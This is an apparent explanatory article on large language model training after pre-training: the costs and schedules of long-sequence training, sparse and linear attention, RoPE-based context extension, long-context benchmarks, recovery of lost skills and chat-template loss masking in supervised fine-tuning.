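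Singhal and colleagues settled on 20% replay, after 40% brought no clear benefit. Their larger, 120-billion-parameter model stayed within 1.2 points of its starting scores on general tests through 65 billion tokens. But replay could not make up for too high a learning rate. The smaller model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell from 79.7% to 78.8% at a rate of $1 \times 10^{-5}$ and to 61.7% at $5 \times 10^{-5}$. The higher rate improved agent skills more, and the team used it for the smaller model anyway.

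Later training can also erase some of what a model learned in mid-training. Instella-MoE's GSM8K score fell from 77.1% to 62.8% while the model trained on long documents, and another 20 billion tokens of mostly mathematics and code raised it to 81.5%. Wolfe describes a repair that needs no more training, in which developers average an earlier checkpoint with a later, more specialised one. This recovers much of the general ability and keeps most of the new skill.

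### Scores that rise too easily

A model can also score higher on a test by getting used to its format. In *PRISM*, Mistral-7B went from 1.7% to 70.7% on MATH-500 after 27 billion tokens. Some of that gain is probably better mathematics, but some may come from learning to finish a solution and state the answer in a form that the checker accepts. Runwal and colleagues also tested two models on the 2026 AIME, which came out after the models had finished training, and found that scores on it rose during reinforcement learning. The models could not have memorised those answers, but practice with the format could still have raised their scores. The K2 Team similarly warns against comparing its mid-trained checkpoints with other developers' base models, because its checkpoints have already been trained on conversations and instructions.

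NVIDIA's team decontaminated its data and also removed agent records in which the agent had looked up the solution. It tested the smaller model in six harnesses, the programs through which a model reads files and runs commands. Mid-training improved SWE-bench Verified scores in all six, by 11.6 points on average. Part of this gain may come from familiarity with the harnesses, since the agent records came from more than ten, including at least four of these six. DeepSWE is a better test of the improvement because its long tasks were new and written from scratch. The larger model's score on it rose from 11.7% to 15.7%, although the model lost one or two points on two other coding tests.

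Developers also need a measure they can follow during the run. The *IQuest-Q1* team uses bits per byte on agent records held out of training. Singhal and colleagues found that similar measures improved with mid-training but did not predict results after fine-tuning well enough to guide decisions, so they rely on a short, fixed fine-tuning run instead.

Benchmark scores from a single checkpoint can also be misleading. During mid-training, K2-Horizon's 3.7-billion-parameter model dropped about 28 points on MMLU-Pro and 15 on GSM8K without a spike in the loss. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint the team tested.

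## Why long sequences are left until late in training

K2-Horizon's sequences stayed at 8,192 tokens (8k) throughout pre-training, then grew 64-fold during mid-training. Across both stages, the dense 32-billion-parameter model processed 92% of its tokens at 8k, and the flagship processed 89%.

Long sequences made up an even smaller share of older models' training. The largest Llama 3 model, from 2024, used about 0.8 trillion tokens, roughly 5% of its total, to lengthen its context window from 8k to 128k. DeepSeek-V3, also from 2024, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens at 4k and then on about 0.13 trillion at 32k and 128k. According to Freeburg, most pre-training in 2026 still uses sequences of 8,192 tokens.

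The usual explanation is that attention over long sequences takes a lot of compute. This explains the practice well for models with ordinary attention, but less well for newer models with much more efficient attention, which also start with short sequences.

### The cost of attention

The estimate of $6N$ operations per token leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens, which depend on the length of the sequence.

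Each layer runs attention several times in parallel, in what are called heads. Let $w$ be the combined width of the heads, meaning the number of heads times the length of each head's vectors. A token at position $t$ compares its query with $t$ keys, which takes about $2wt$ multiplications and additions. The weighted sum of $t$ values takes another $2wt$. In a sequence of $n$ tokens the average position is $n/2$, so the two steps together average $2wn$ operations per token in each layer. Working out the updates takes about twice as much again, as it does for the weights. For a model with $L$ layers, the total per token is

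$$C_{\text{token}} \approx 6N + 6Lwn$$

The second term grows in proportion to the sequence length, so the total attention computation for a whole sequence grows with the square of that length. SGLang, a project that develops software for running language models, gives an equivalent count of about $n^2/2$ comparisons for a sequence of length $n$.

K2-Horizon's 32-billion-parameter model has 64 layers, each with 64 heads of width 128, so $w$ is 8,192. At a sequence length of 8k, attention takes $6 \times 64 \times 8{,}192 \times 8{,}192$, or about $2.6 \times 10^{10}$ operations per token. The weights take $1.9 \times 10^{11}$, so attention adds about 13%. The table applies the formula to the model's full schedule, using the dimensions and token counts in *K2-Horizon*.

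| Sequence length | Attention compared with weights | Cost per token compared with 8k | Tokens | Share of tokens | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8k | 0.13 | 1.0 | 21.92T | 92.0% | 80.0% |
| 32k | 0.53 | 1.4 | 1.10T | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| 128k | 2.1 | 2.8 | 0.50T | 2.1% | 5.0% |
| 512k | 8.5 | 8.4 | 0.31T | 1.3% | 9.5% |

Training entirely on 512k-token sequences would take about eight times as much compute as training on 8k-token sequences. The actual schedule took only about 15% more compute than using 8k sequences throughout. Even so, the compute used for the 0.31 trillion tokens at 512k would have been enough to train on another 2.6 trillion tokens at 8k.

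Attention uses as much compute as the weights when $n = N/(Lw)$, which is about 61,000 tokens for this model. The flagship reaches this point at almost the same length, 63,000 tokens, because it has fewer active parameters but also narrower attention. Smaller models usually reach it at shorter lengths. For the 3.7-billion-parameter model it is about 26,000 tokens, and at 512k tokens attention uses 20 times as much compute as the weights.

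This also limits how much compute a mixture-of-experts model saves. K2-Horizon's 36B-A4B has about a seventh as many active parameters as the dense 32-billion-parameter model, and by the formula it needs about a sixth of the compute per token at 8k. At 512k it needs about a third, because leaving experts idle doesn't reduce the number of comparisons between tokens.

### When a sequence holds many documents

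These figures assume that every token attends to everything before it. If the developer masks attention between packed documents, and the software skips the masked pairs, the cost depends on the lengths of the documents instead. For documents of lengths $d_1, d_2, \dots$ in one sequence, the formula holds with $n$ replaced by

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\sum_i d_i^2}{\sum_i d_i}$$

Suppose a 512k sequence contains one document of 256k tokens and 256 documents of 1k each. Its effective length is about 128k, so attention takes 2.1 times as much compute as the weights instead of 8.5 times. If all the documents were 1k long, attention would add less than 2%, however long the sequence was.

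With masking, the figures in the table are upper limits. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a model trained with such a mask, and so does Tim Rots's *Kimi K3 — a from-scratch implementation* (2026), an independent reconstruction of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Long sequences full of short documents need little computation when masked, but a model can't learn to use distant text from them.

### Fitting one sequence into memory

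Training also needs memory for activations, the vectors that each layer produces. The software uses them to work out how each weight should change, so it has to keep them or calculate them again. Applied Compute, an AI company that has worked on training Kimi K3, distinguishes memory that grows with model size, such as the weights, from memory that grows with the number of tokens, such as activations and the scores for the next token.

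K2-Horizon's 32-billion-parameter model produces a vector of 5,120 numbers per token in each of its 64 layers. At two bytes per number, storing just one such vector per layer takes 5.4 gigabytes for an 8k-token sequence and 344 gigabytes for a 512k-token sequence. The scores for all 250,624 vocabulary entries would take another 263 gigabytes at 512k. Each chip used to train the model has 141 gigabytes of memory, which must also hold a share of the weights.

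Sixty-four sequences of 8k tokens contain as many tokens as one sequence of 512k, but the software can put the short ones on different chips or process them one after another. It can't treat the parts of the long sequence as separate jobs, because later tokens need the keys and values of earlier ones.

The K2 Team handled this with context parallelism, which splits a sequence into consecutive chunks and gives each chunk to a different chip or group of chips. In each layer, a chip collects the keys and values from the others and keeps those that come before its own tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the team kept sequences of up to 32k tokens whole, split 128k sequences into four chunks and split 512k sequences into 16. It also split the weights across pairs of chips, so each 512k sequence occupied 32 chips. The flagship also needed 32 chips, in four groups of eight.

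Splitting a sequence across chips adds communication and can leave the work uneven. If one unbroken document is cut into 16 equal chunks, the last chunk requires 31 times as many comparisons as the first. DeepSeek had a further problem with V4, which merges neighbouring keys and values into single entries. A group of tokens to be merged can be split between two chips, so each chip first sends its last few keys and values to the next.

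Longer sequences also mean fewer sequences per batch if the number of tokens stays the same. A batch for the 32-billion-parameter model contained 2,432 sequences at 8k tokens each but only 38 at 512k. If each were one long document, every weight update would be based on just 38 documents. That is too few for learning about the world in general, though it may matter less late in training, when the learning rate is low.

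### Few documents are long

Most documents do not need a long context window. Freeburg found a median document length of 244 tokens in a web corpus, so more than thirty such documents would fit into an 8,192-token window. In a corpus of books, the median was 77,297 tokens. *Moby-Dick* would take up 35 sequences at 8k, five at 64k and one at 512k.

Books have also become a smaller part of open training data. They made up about 15% of The Pile, a corpus from 2020, and 4.5% of the mix for Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023. In the Allen Institute for AI's Dolma corpus of 2024 they made up 0.2%, and its successor, Dolma 3, has no separate source of books. Other long texts exist, including whole code repositories and records of agents' work, but a developer who wanted 20 trillion tokens of long documents would have to repeat documents many times or generate most of them.

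DeepSeek put particular effort into collecting long documents for V4, especially scientific papers and technical reports. Moonshot AI made some of its own for Kimi K3. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, the company rearranged and joined documents and smaller tasks to make tasks that a model could solve only by combining information from across a million tokens. The concern was that the model would otherwise learn to attend mostly to nearby text, since it can predict most text well from what came just before.

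A model can also learn a great deal from short text. Everything our museum page covers about tides fits into about 900 tokens, so a 512k window would add nothing. Most facts, grammar and short programs don't need a long window either. By the end of the first step of mid-training, K2-Horizon's flagship had trained on 93% of its tokens at 8k and none at more than 32k, and its MMLU score barely rose after that. But MMLU questions are short, so this is little evidence of how well the model handles long documents.

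The design of V4 reflects how much prediction depends on nearby text. The first two layers of the smaller version, V4-Flash, can attend only to the last 128 tokens. DeepSeek also gives every later layer direct access to these tokens, partly because recent tokens are usually the most relevant.

### Sparse attention

If developers leave long sequences until late in training only because attention takes so much compute, then attention that takes less compute should let them use long sequences from the start. Two model families from 2026 are close to a test of this.

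In sparse attention, each token attends to only a selection of earlier positions. DeepSeek-V4 combines this with compression, alternating between two types of layer. In compressed sparse attention, the model uses learned weights to merge the sequence's keys and values into one entry for every four tokens. A small component called the lightning indexer then scores all the earlier entries against the current token, and the main attention uses only those with the highest scores, 512 in V4-Flash and 1,024 in the larger V4-Pro. In heavily compressed attention, the model keeps one entry for every 128 tokens, and the main attention uses all the earlier entries.

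In an ordinary attention layer, the last token of a million-token sequence is compared with about 1,049,000 positions. In V4-Flash's compressed sparse layers, the indexer scores about 262,000 entries, and the main attention reads 640 (the 512 the indexer selected and the last 128 tokens). In the heavily compressed layers, the main attention reads about 8,300.

The indexer's work still grows with the square of the sequence length, but with a much smaller constant. It has a quarter as many entries to compare, its heads are a quarter as wide, and it computes scores but not the weighted sum of values. Together these differences cut the arithmetic to about 1/32 of what ordinary attention would need with V4-Flash's main heads. The indexer also uses four-bit numbers, which take less memory and can be faster to process.

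DeepSeek mainly wanted to make long contexts practical to use. When a model writes, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. For K2-Horizon's 32-billion-parameter model, this store would take 137 gigabytes for one 512k sequence, nearly all of a chip's memory. DeepSeek estimates that V4's store at a million tokens is about 2% of what a common layout would need. K2-Horizon uses that layout, which has eight sets of keys and values per layer, each 128 wide.

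### Linear attention

Linear attention goes further and replaces the growing store with a matrix of fixed size. The version in Kimi K3, called Kimi Delta Attention, updates this matrix $S$ after each token:

$$\tilde S_t = \text{Diag}(\alpha_t)\,S_{t-1}, \qquad S_t = \tilde S_t + \beta_t\,k_t\left(v_t - \tilde S_t^{\top}k_t\right)^{\top}$$

Here $k_t$ and $v_t$ are the token's key and value. The factors in $\alpha_t$, one for each row of the matrix, shrink old content. The product $\tilde S_t^{\top}k_t$ is the value currently stored under the new key, and the layer writes in only the difference between that and the new value, scaled by $\beta_t$. The layer reads from the matrix by multiplying it by the token's query.

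An update takes the same amount of computation at position 100 as at position 1,000,000, so the computation per token does not depend on sequence length. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on another model with this kind of attention, compares using a separate factor for each row of a head's matrix with an earlier version that shrinks the whole matrix by a single factor. In tests on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, the separate factors lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 points.

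A fixed-size matrix cannot record a million tokens exactly, so both models use one layer of full attention for every three of linear attention. Kimi K3 has 69 linear layers and 24 full ones, according to Sebastian Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. In K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI released in November 2026, the 24 full layers also became sparse, so each token reads at most 2,048 positions in them.

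Linear attention helps little with short sequences. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) cites earlier work in which linear attention became faster than ordinary attention only at about 8k tokens. That fits the calculation for K2-Horizon, where attention adds only 13% at that length.

The remaining full-attention layers still add a lot of computation at a million tokens. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters and 96 attention heads, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card. If each head is 128 wide, a typical size, the 24 full-attention layers add about 2% to the computation the weights require at 8k tokens, 19% at 64k and 300% at a million. With full attention in all 93 layers, the increase at a million tokens would be about 1,150%.

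### What cheaper attention changed

Both families still lengthen their sequences in steps.

| Model | Attention | Sequence lengths in training |
|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | Full | 8k in pre-training; 32k, 128k and 512k in mid-training |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash and V4-Pro | Compressed, mostly sparse after an initial period | 4k, 16k, 64k, 1M |
| Kimi K3 | Three linear layers for each full one | 8k and 64k in pre-training; 256k and 1M in the final cooldown |

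However, the steps came at very different times. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash with dense attention, which reads every available entry, for the first trillion tokens. It introduced sparse attention when the sequences reached 64k and kept it for the rest of the run. This implies that about 31 trillion of the model's 32 trillion training tokens came in sequences of 64k or more. For K2-Horizon's flagship, the share at 128k or more was under 5%.

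This is good evidence that compute is a large part of the reason, since the developer that greatly reduced the compute needed for attention also moved to long sequences much earlier. But many of V4-Flash's 64k sequences presumably contained dozens of short documents, with attention masked between them. The longer sequences mainly let DeepSeek avoid splitting documents longer than 4k or 16k tokens, and only a minority of the tokens can have come from documents that filled the window.

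Even V4's start on short sequences may be due to compute limits. An untrained indexer would pick entries roughly at random, so the model needs a period of dense attention before it can learn which entries to attend to. DeepSeek also trained the indexer in a short separate stage before switching to sparse attention. Dense attention takes the least compute on short sequences, so 4k is a sensible starting length. V4-Pro had a longer dense period than V4-Flash.

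Kimi K3 is a harder case for the compute explanation, because its linear layers need no such period. Neurohive says its schedule saves compute by confining long sequences to a small share of the budget. This is convincing for the last steps, since by the estimate above, a token in a million-token sequence takes about four times as much compute as one at 8k. The same comparison gives 16 times for K2-Horizon's 32-billion-parameter model, so K3's increase is much smaller, but it is still too large for a whole run.

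Saving compute is a weaker reason to begin at 8k instead of 64k. Starting at 64k would have raised the compute per token by about 16%, and by much less with masking between documents. Saving up to 16% is worthwhile in a run of this size, but memory, communication between chips and the shortage of long documents probably matter about as much.

Changes to position encoding can't explain in general why long sequences come late, either. K2-Horizon needed such changes as its context window grew, but Kimi K3 has no separate position encoding and was still trained at four successive lengths. Both V4 and K3 were trained on their longest sequences last, when the learning rate is usually falling and developers are using their scarcest data anyway.

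Comparing finished models cannot separate these reasons because the models differ in too many other ways. A cleaner experiment would train two models on the same documents, with the same total compute and the same low-compute attention mechanism, but start one on 8k-token sequences and the other on 64k-token sequences. If the second did no better on long documents, there would be little reason to start with long sequences, even when attention takes very little compute.

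## Extending the context window

A model trained only on 8,192-token sequences usually fails on much longer ones, even when the hardware can process them. The main cause is how the model encodes position, so developers change that encoding and then continue training on longer sequences.

### Why longer inputs fail

Attention scores how well a query matches a key. Without further information, the score is the same whether the two tokens are neighbours or a thousand tokens apart. Most models make distance count with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Jianlin Su and colleagues introduced in 2021. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates the point by an angle that grows with the token's position. At position $t$, pair $i$ turns by the angle

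$$t\,\theta_i, \qquad \theta_i = \text{base}^{-2i/d}$$

Here $d$ is how many numbers RoPE rotates in each attention head (128 in K2-Horizon's dense 32-billion-parameter model), and the pairs run from 0 to $d/2 - 1$. For a query at position $t$ and a key at position $s$, pair $i$ adds

$$|q_i|\,|k_i|\cos\big((t-s)\,\theta_i + \phi_i\big)$$

to the match score, where $\phi_i$ is the angle between the two points before rotation. Position therefore affects the score only through the distance $t-s$. Pair 0 turns by 57 degrees per token, which helps the model tell neighbouring tokens apart. The last pairs turn very slowly and distinguish nearby text from distant text.

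The number of tokens a pair needs for a full turn is its wavelength:

$$\lambda_i = 2\pi \cdot \text{base}^{2i/d}$$

K2-Horizon's pre-training used a base of 500,000, which gives wavelengths from 6.3 tokens to 2.6 million. In the 32-billion-parameter model, 29 of the 64 pairs don't complete a turn within 8,192 tokens, so longer distances rotate them to angles that did not occur in training. The other 35 pairs only repeat angles that did. The slowest pair turns by about one degree over 8,192 tokens and by 74 degrees over 512k, and the model has not been trained to interpret a match at 74 degrees.

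A model can fail abruptly on texts longer than its context window. Liu and colleagues tested how well Moonlight-16B-A3B, a Moonshot AI model with an 8k-token window, finds information in long texts. It scored 89.5% at 8k tokens and zero at 16k.

### Slowing the rotation

Position interpolation, which Shouyuan Chen and colleagues at Meta proposed in 2023, divides every position by the factor $s$ by which the window grows. When the window grows from 8k to 64k tokens, position 65,536 becomes 8,192, so every angle stays within the trained range. But this makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart, because pair 0 now turns by only 7 degrees per token.

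Raising the base avoids this. It leaves pair 0 alone and slows each later pair a little more than the one before. YaRN, a method from Bowen Peng and colleagues, treats the pairs according to how many turns they complete within the original window:

$$\theta_i' = \theta_i\left(\gamma_i + \frac{1-\gamma_i}{s}\right)$$

With the usual settings, pairs that complete more than 32 turns have $\gamma_i = 1$ and keep their speed, while pairs that complete less than one turn have $\gamma_i = 0$ and slow down by the full factor $s$. Between these limits, $\gamma_i$ changes gradually. YaRN also multiplies the match scores by a constant, about 1.46 for $s = 8$, because a longer text spreads attention over more tokens.

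The table shows how many tokens some of the pairs need for a full turn when the window grows from 8k to 64k.

| Pair | Original, base 500,000 | Interpolation | Base raised to 4 million | YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 50 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 16 | 167 | 1,340 | 281 | 167 |
| 32 | 4,440 | 35,500 | 12,600 | 29,900 |
| 48 | 118,000 | 945,000 | 562,000 | 945,000 |
| 63 | 2.6 million | 20.5 million | 19.8 million | 20.5 million |

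Even with a higher base, some pairs turn further than they did in pre-training. For example, pair 48 turned by at most 25 degrees in pre-training, but with a base of 4 million it turns by 42 degrees over 64k tokens. The model has to learn these larger angles by training on long sequences.

Developers often raise the base in steps as the window grows. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model from Zyphra whose base went from 10,000 at 4k tokens to 1 million at 32k and 5 million at 128k. *K2-Horizon* also describes raising the base from 500,000 as the sequences lengthened. Raising it to 10 million, for example, would slow the slowest pair about 19-fold, while the window grew 64-fold.

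Another option is to leave some or all of the model without position encoding, so no unfamiliar angles can arise there. Such a model still gets some information about order, because each token can attend only to earlier ones. Kimi K3 uses no separate position encoding, and its linear layers also get order from processing tokens in sequence. Partial versions are common. The K2-Horizon flagship and ZAYA1-8B rotate only half of the numbers in each head, and AMD's Instella-MoE rotates a quarter.

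There is little clean evidence on which remedy works best. For Instella-MoE, Liu and colleagues raised the base from 10,000 to 8 million and added YaRN. They report that the model used long inputs substantially worse without these changes, but they give no figures, and the comparison changes both settings at once. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) found that a recipe with YaRN did worse than simply raising the base on all three models they tried. However, they think the likelier cause is that the YaRN recipe also spent half its tokens at 32k instead of 64k.

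### Advertised and usable length

The simplest test of a long context is to hide a fact in a long text and ask the model for it. For example, a tester could insert the year our museum installed its tide gauge into a 300-page novel. RULER is a set of artificial tasks like this one, of increasing difficulty. HELMET adds more realistic work, such as answering questions from retrieved documents, ranking search results and learning a task from many examples in the prompt. A third measure, LongPPL, is perplexity calculated only on tokens that the model needs distant text to predict. All three measures agreed closely across the models that Bertsch and colleagues trained.

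The advertised window is usually the longest sequence used in training, and scores tend to fall well before it. Instella-MoE has a 64k window, but its RULER score falls from 86.2% at 8k to 82.8% at 16k, 77.9% at 32k and 70.8% at 64k. If a user needed 85%, the usable length would be 8k. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model drops from 90.6% at 8k to 67.8% at 64k.

Some developers do not test their models at the full context length used in training. Yandex trained its AliceAI model on sequences of 256k tokens but tested it only up to 128k, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* warns that the scores do not show how well the model performs at 256k.

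Scores also depend on the test setup. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, Llama-3.2-3B scored zero on RULER at every length, even 8k, yet its HELMET scores were close to those of other small models. A problem with the prompt or answer format seems more likely than a total inability to find facts. HELMET scores from different reports are not comparable because teams run different subsets of its tasks. Bertsch and colleagues left out the tasks that require long answers.

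### Steps, tokens and learning rates

*Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most gradual recipes. Apertus is a family of open models from Swiss public institutions, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The table compares its extension with three others.

| Model | Sequence length | Tokens per step | Learning rate, relative to pre-training peak |
|---|---|---|---|
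| Apertus 1.5 | 8k → 32k → 64k → 128k → 256k | 50B to 63B each | Fixed at the final value of the previous stage |
| Instella-MoE | 4k → 64k | 194B, then 20B to recover lost skills | 50% falling to zero, then 25% falling |
| AliceAI | 8k → 32k → 256k | 50B, then 240B | 5% |
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 8k → 32k → 128k → 512k | 1.09T, 503B, then 318B | 100% falling to 10%, then 10% |

The number of intermediate steps may not matter much. Yandex found that a longer stage at 32k did little for AliceAI's scores on long texts, so it used most of the extension budget at 256k. Bertsch and colleagues' YaRN experiment, in which a step at 32k replaced half the training at 64k, also suggests that the number of steps matters little. Intermediate steps do save compute, though.

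After the extension, Yandex returned to a 128k-token context window and trained on another 280 billion tokens of reasoning and agent data. The longest agent records tended to contain noise and redundant steps, and most of the useful examples fit in 128k. The shorter window saved compute, which Yandex used to train on more of these examples.

Learning rates differ more than tenfold between these recipes. Xu and colleagues chose a low, fixed rate to limit changes to an already trained model. Liu and colleagues raised the rate back to half its pre-training peak, and their model became somewhat worse at mathematics, though different data could also explain the decline.

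Token budgets differ even more. Bertsch and colleagues got useful long-context ability from 1 billion tokens and better results from 50 billion. ZAYA1-8B was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens at a context length of 32k and another 660 billion at 128k, the latter as part of fine-tuning. Washbourne and colleagues believe that this much training at long lengths gives a better base for reinforcement learning, and credit a compressed form of attention with making it practical. The largest budgets, including K2-Horizon's, also cover training in mathematics, code and agent skills, so they are a poor guide to how many tokens extension alone requires.

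### Long documents, synthetic tasks and short text

Training on long sequences helps only if they contain distant information that helps predict later tokens. If masking confines attention to short documents, the model is not trained on new angles for the slowly rotating RoPE pairs.

In each Apertus step, most tokens were replayed from the general mix of the preceding stage. The long material consisted of long documents in English and other languages, image and audio data, and synthetic tasks, and it made up roughly 35% to 45% of each step for the 8-billion-parameter model. Natural long documents with images were so scarce that at 128k they filled only 34% of the image budget, and shorter documents supplied the rest.

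A program can calculate the answers to the synthetic tasks. One task is to count how often certain words occur in a document. Another is to restore the original order of a document's shuffled sections. A third is to find a fact hidden among similar made-up listings. Xu and colleagues varied the wording of the questions and answers so that the model could not rely on one format. They counted around 5 billion tokens of these tasks per step, but computed the loss only on the answers. These made up about 0.3% of the tokens at 32k and 0.05% at 256k, which is only 2 or 3 million tokens at 256k. Tasks like these resemble RULER, so a high RULER score after such training may partly reflect familiarity.

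A developer can also build long examples from short documents. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyLong*, start with a document and find the tokens that the model is most uncertain about. A search then retrieves other documents that might help. A document $B$ counts as helpful if putting it in front of the original text lowers the model's uncertainty $H$ about token $x_i$ by a large enough share:

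$$\Delta H = \frac{H(x_i \mid x_{<i}) - H(x_i \mid B, x_{<i})}{H(x_i \mid x_{<i})}$$

The program adds distractors that resemble the helpful documents, shuffles all the documents together, and places them before the original text. To predict the uncertain tokens well, the model has to find the right document far back in the context.

An earlier, related method used the starting model to build all the training examples at once. Jia and colleagues instead rebuilt them with the current model at each of four stages, because dependencies that were hard at first soon became easy. They extended the context window of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 32k to 128k tokens by training it on 4 billion tokens.

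| Model | RULER at 64k | RULER at 128k | RULER average, 8k to 32k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before extension | 65.4 | 63.2 | 81.8 |
| Examples built once | 69.9 | 63.5 | 80.5 |
| Examples rebuilt at each stage | 71.1 | 66.0 | 82.1 |

The new method also adds distractors, so the gain does not come from rebuilding alone. At 128k tokens, training on the examples built once hardly improved the original model, which shows that some long training data helps very little.

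Training on synthetic long data can also make a model rely too heavily on the documents it is given. Yandex saw this after training AliceAI on questions about supplied documents. The team tested the model on factual questions with and without related documents that did not contain the answer. These documents lowered scores by 30% to 40%, even though scores on standard long-context tests had gone up. Adding training examples with irrelevant documents cut the drop to 10%. This matters for any assistant that uses a search engine, since search results often contain a lot of irrelevant text.

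### Architecture choices that hurt later

Developers fix a model's architecture long before they extend its window. To find out how much that choice matters, Bertsch and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and two universities trained OlmPool, a set of 26 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Every model saw the same 140 billion tokens in the same order, followed by 10 billion tokens at 64k with a raised RoPE base. The models differed in four choices, each of which at least one of the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families has made:

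- normalising queries and keys to a standard size, which makes training more stable
- grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values to save memory
- sliding-window attention, in which three of every four layers can see only the last 4,096 tokens
- pre-training on sequences of 4,096 tokens instead of 8,192

After extension, HELMET scores at 32k ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. Most of the choices did little harm alone. Shorter pre-training sequences and sliding windows each lowered the score by 1 or 2 points on average. Normalisation had the largest effect. Replacing Olmo 3's normalisation scheme with the more common one raised the score by 6 points, and adding Olmo 3's scheme to the Llama 3 architecture lowered it by 3.8.

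Combining the choices lowered scores much more than using one alone. Sliding windows lowered the score by 1.1 points in a model without grouped-query attention and by an average of 9 points in models with it. The lowest-scoring model used both, along with normalised queries and keys. The number of the four choices a model used explained 67% of the variation in scores.

One possible reason is that a head's attention weights must add up to one even when no token is relevant. Models without the normalisation tended to put the spare weight on the first few tokens, where it probably does little harm. The models that did this more also handled long texts better, but this is only a correlation.

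Tests on short text were poor predictors of long-context performance. The average score on 16 standard benchmarks before extension explained 17% of the variation in later HELMET scores, and the pre-training loss explained 29%. Even HELMET's own 8k version, run before extension, explained only 32%. The loss during extension explained 6%.

More training did not close the gap either. Bertsch and colleagues extended three of the architectures with 1, 10 and 50 billion tokens. All three improved, but the worst still performed less well after 50 billion tokens than the Llama 3 architecture did after 1 billion. They also followed two architectures through a longer pre-training run and extended checkpoints taken between 70 billion and 2 trillion tokens. The gap between them stayed fairly constant, so a short trial extension early in pre-training can reveal a problem while there is still time to change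 the design.

The study did not test mixture-of-experts models or the budgets of frontier runs, so its results may not carry over to them. A developer may also accept some loss to save memory; K2-Horizon's models, for instance, all use grouped-query attention. But the study suggests that many published extension recipes look better than they are, because their creators tested them mainly on Llama models, which are unusually easy to extend.

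### Can mid-training do the job?

If mid-training already uses long sequences, a separate extension stage might be unnecessary. Singhal and colleagues tested this on NVIDIA's 30-billion-parameter model, starting from a checkpoint pre-trained at a context length of 8k tokens. One version went straight to a long-context stage at a length of 1 million tokens. Another was instead mid-trained on 100 billion tokens at a length of 256k, and a third had both stages. The table gives their RULER scores.

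| Training after 8k | 8k | 32k | 64k | 128k | 256k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-context stage at 1M | 94.1 | 90.5 | 85.9 | 81.3 | 76.6 |
| Mid-training at 256k | 92.3 | 87.8 | 81.9 | 76.1 | 62.2 |
| Mid-training, then long-context stage | 92.1 | 89.8 | 86.6 | 83.8 | 79.7 |

Mid-training alone came within about five points of the separate stage up to 128k but fell 14 points short at 256k, even though it used that length. This is likely because almost all its documents were shorter than 256k, so few examples required the model to use text from that far back. Doing both gave the best results from 64k upwards, but that model had also trained on 100 billion more tokens than the one that skipped mid-training, which may explain some of its lead.

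The order of the stages matters too. For its larger model, NVIDIA started mid-training from a checkpoint that could already handle 1 million tokens. After training on 25 billion tokens at a context length of 256k, the model's RULER score at 1 million tokens had fallen from 79.9% to 33.0%. Another 9 billion tokens of long-context data raised it to 81.0%. Models can evidently lose the ability to use very long inputs easily but regain it quickly, which is a good reason to train on the longest sequences last.

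### Losing skill on short tasks

Training on long documents can weaken skills unrelated to length, as the drop in Instella-MoE's GSM8K score showed. The model's score on HumanEval+, a test of writing short Python functions, also fell, from 59.9% to 55.0%. Its score on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, fell by only 2 points, so a team tracking MMLU alone could have missed most of the decline.

Liu and colleagues tried four data mixes to repair the damage. A broad general mix raised GSM8K by less than 2 points. A mix with more mathematics fully restored GSM8K but left HumanEval+ at 57.6%. The mix they chose, with plenty of mathematics and code, also raised HumanEval+ to 65.7%, higher than before the extension, but the average RULER score fell from 83.9% to 79.4%. The loss on HELMET was largest at 64k, where the score fell from 41.0 to 36.2. The repair data was mostly short, though the team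 packed it into 64k sequences.

Some apparent losses of skill come from software errors. When Xu and colleagues converted Apertus checkpoints for testing, the conversion silently dropped the RoPE scaling settings. The converted models scored worse than the originals, which explained part of the apparent loss.

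## Supervised fine-tuning

After mid-training, a model can continue almost any text, including very long documents. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to continue conversations as a helpful assistant would. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the training text now consists of example conversations and task records, and the loss is computed only on the assistant's part.

### How a conversation becomes training text

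A model reads one sequence of tokens, so software uses a chat template to format each conversation as a single text. *Jais 3* (2026) describes a family of Arabic-focused models that MBZUAI and its partners built from K2-Horizon, and both families use the same template. Special markers show where each turn starts and ends, and a role name labels the turn as user, assistant, tool or system. The system turn holds the developer's instructions and any tool definitions. When someone sends a message, the software adds the markers that open the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there.

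Suppose a visitor asks an assistant on our museum's website about tomorrow's high tides. Training under Jais 3's rules would treat the parts of the conversation as follows.

| Part of the sequence | Counts towards the loss? |
|---|---|
| System message defining a tool that looks up tide times | No |
| The visitor's question | No |
| Tag that opens the reasoning | No |
| Reasoning about which date to look up, and the tag that closes it | Yes |
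| Call to the tool, with the date | Yes |
| Times that the tool returns | No |
| Answer giving the two times | Yes |
| End-of-text token | Yes |

The software supplies the opening reasoning tag, so the model does not have to write it. The model must learn when to stop reasoning and when to end its output, so the closing tag and the end-of-text token both count toward the loss. If a conversation contains several answers, all of them count toward the loss.

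Jais 3's developers average the loss over all the trained tokens in a batch. A reply with 20,000 tokens of reasoning therefore has 100 times the weight of a 200-token reply in the loss, and short replies have much effect only if there are many of them.

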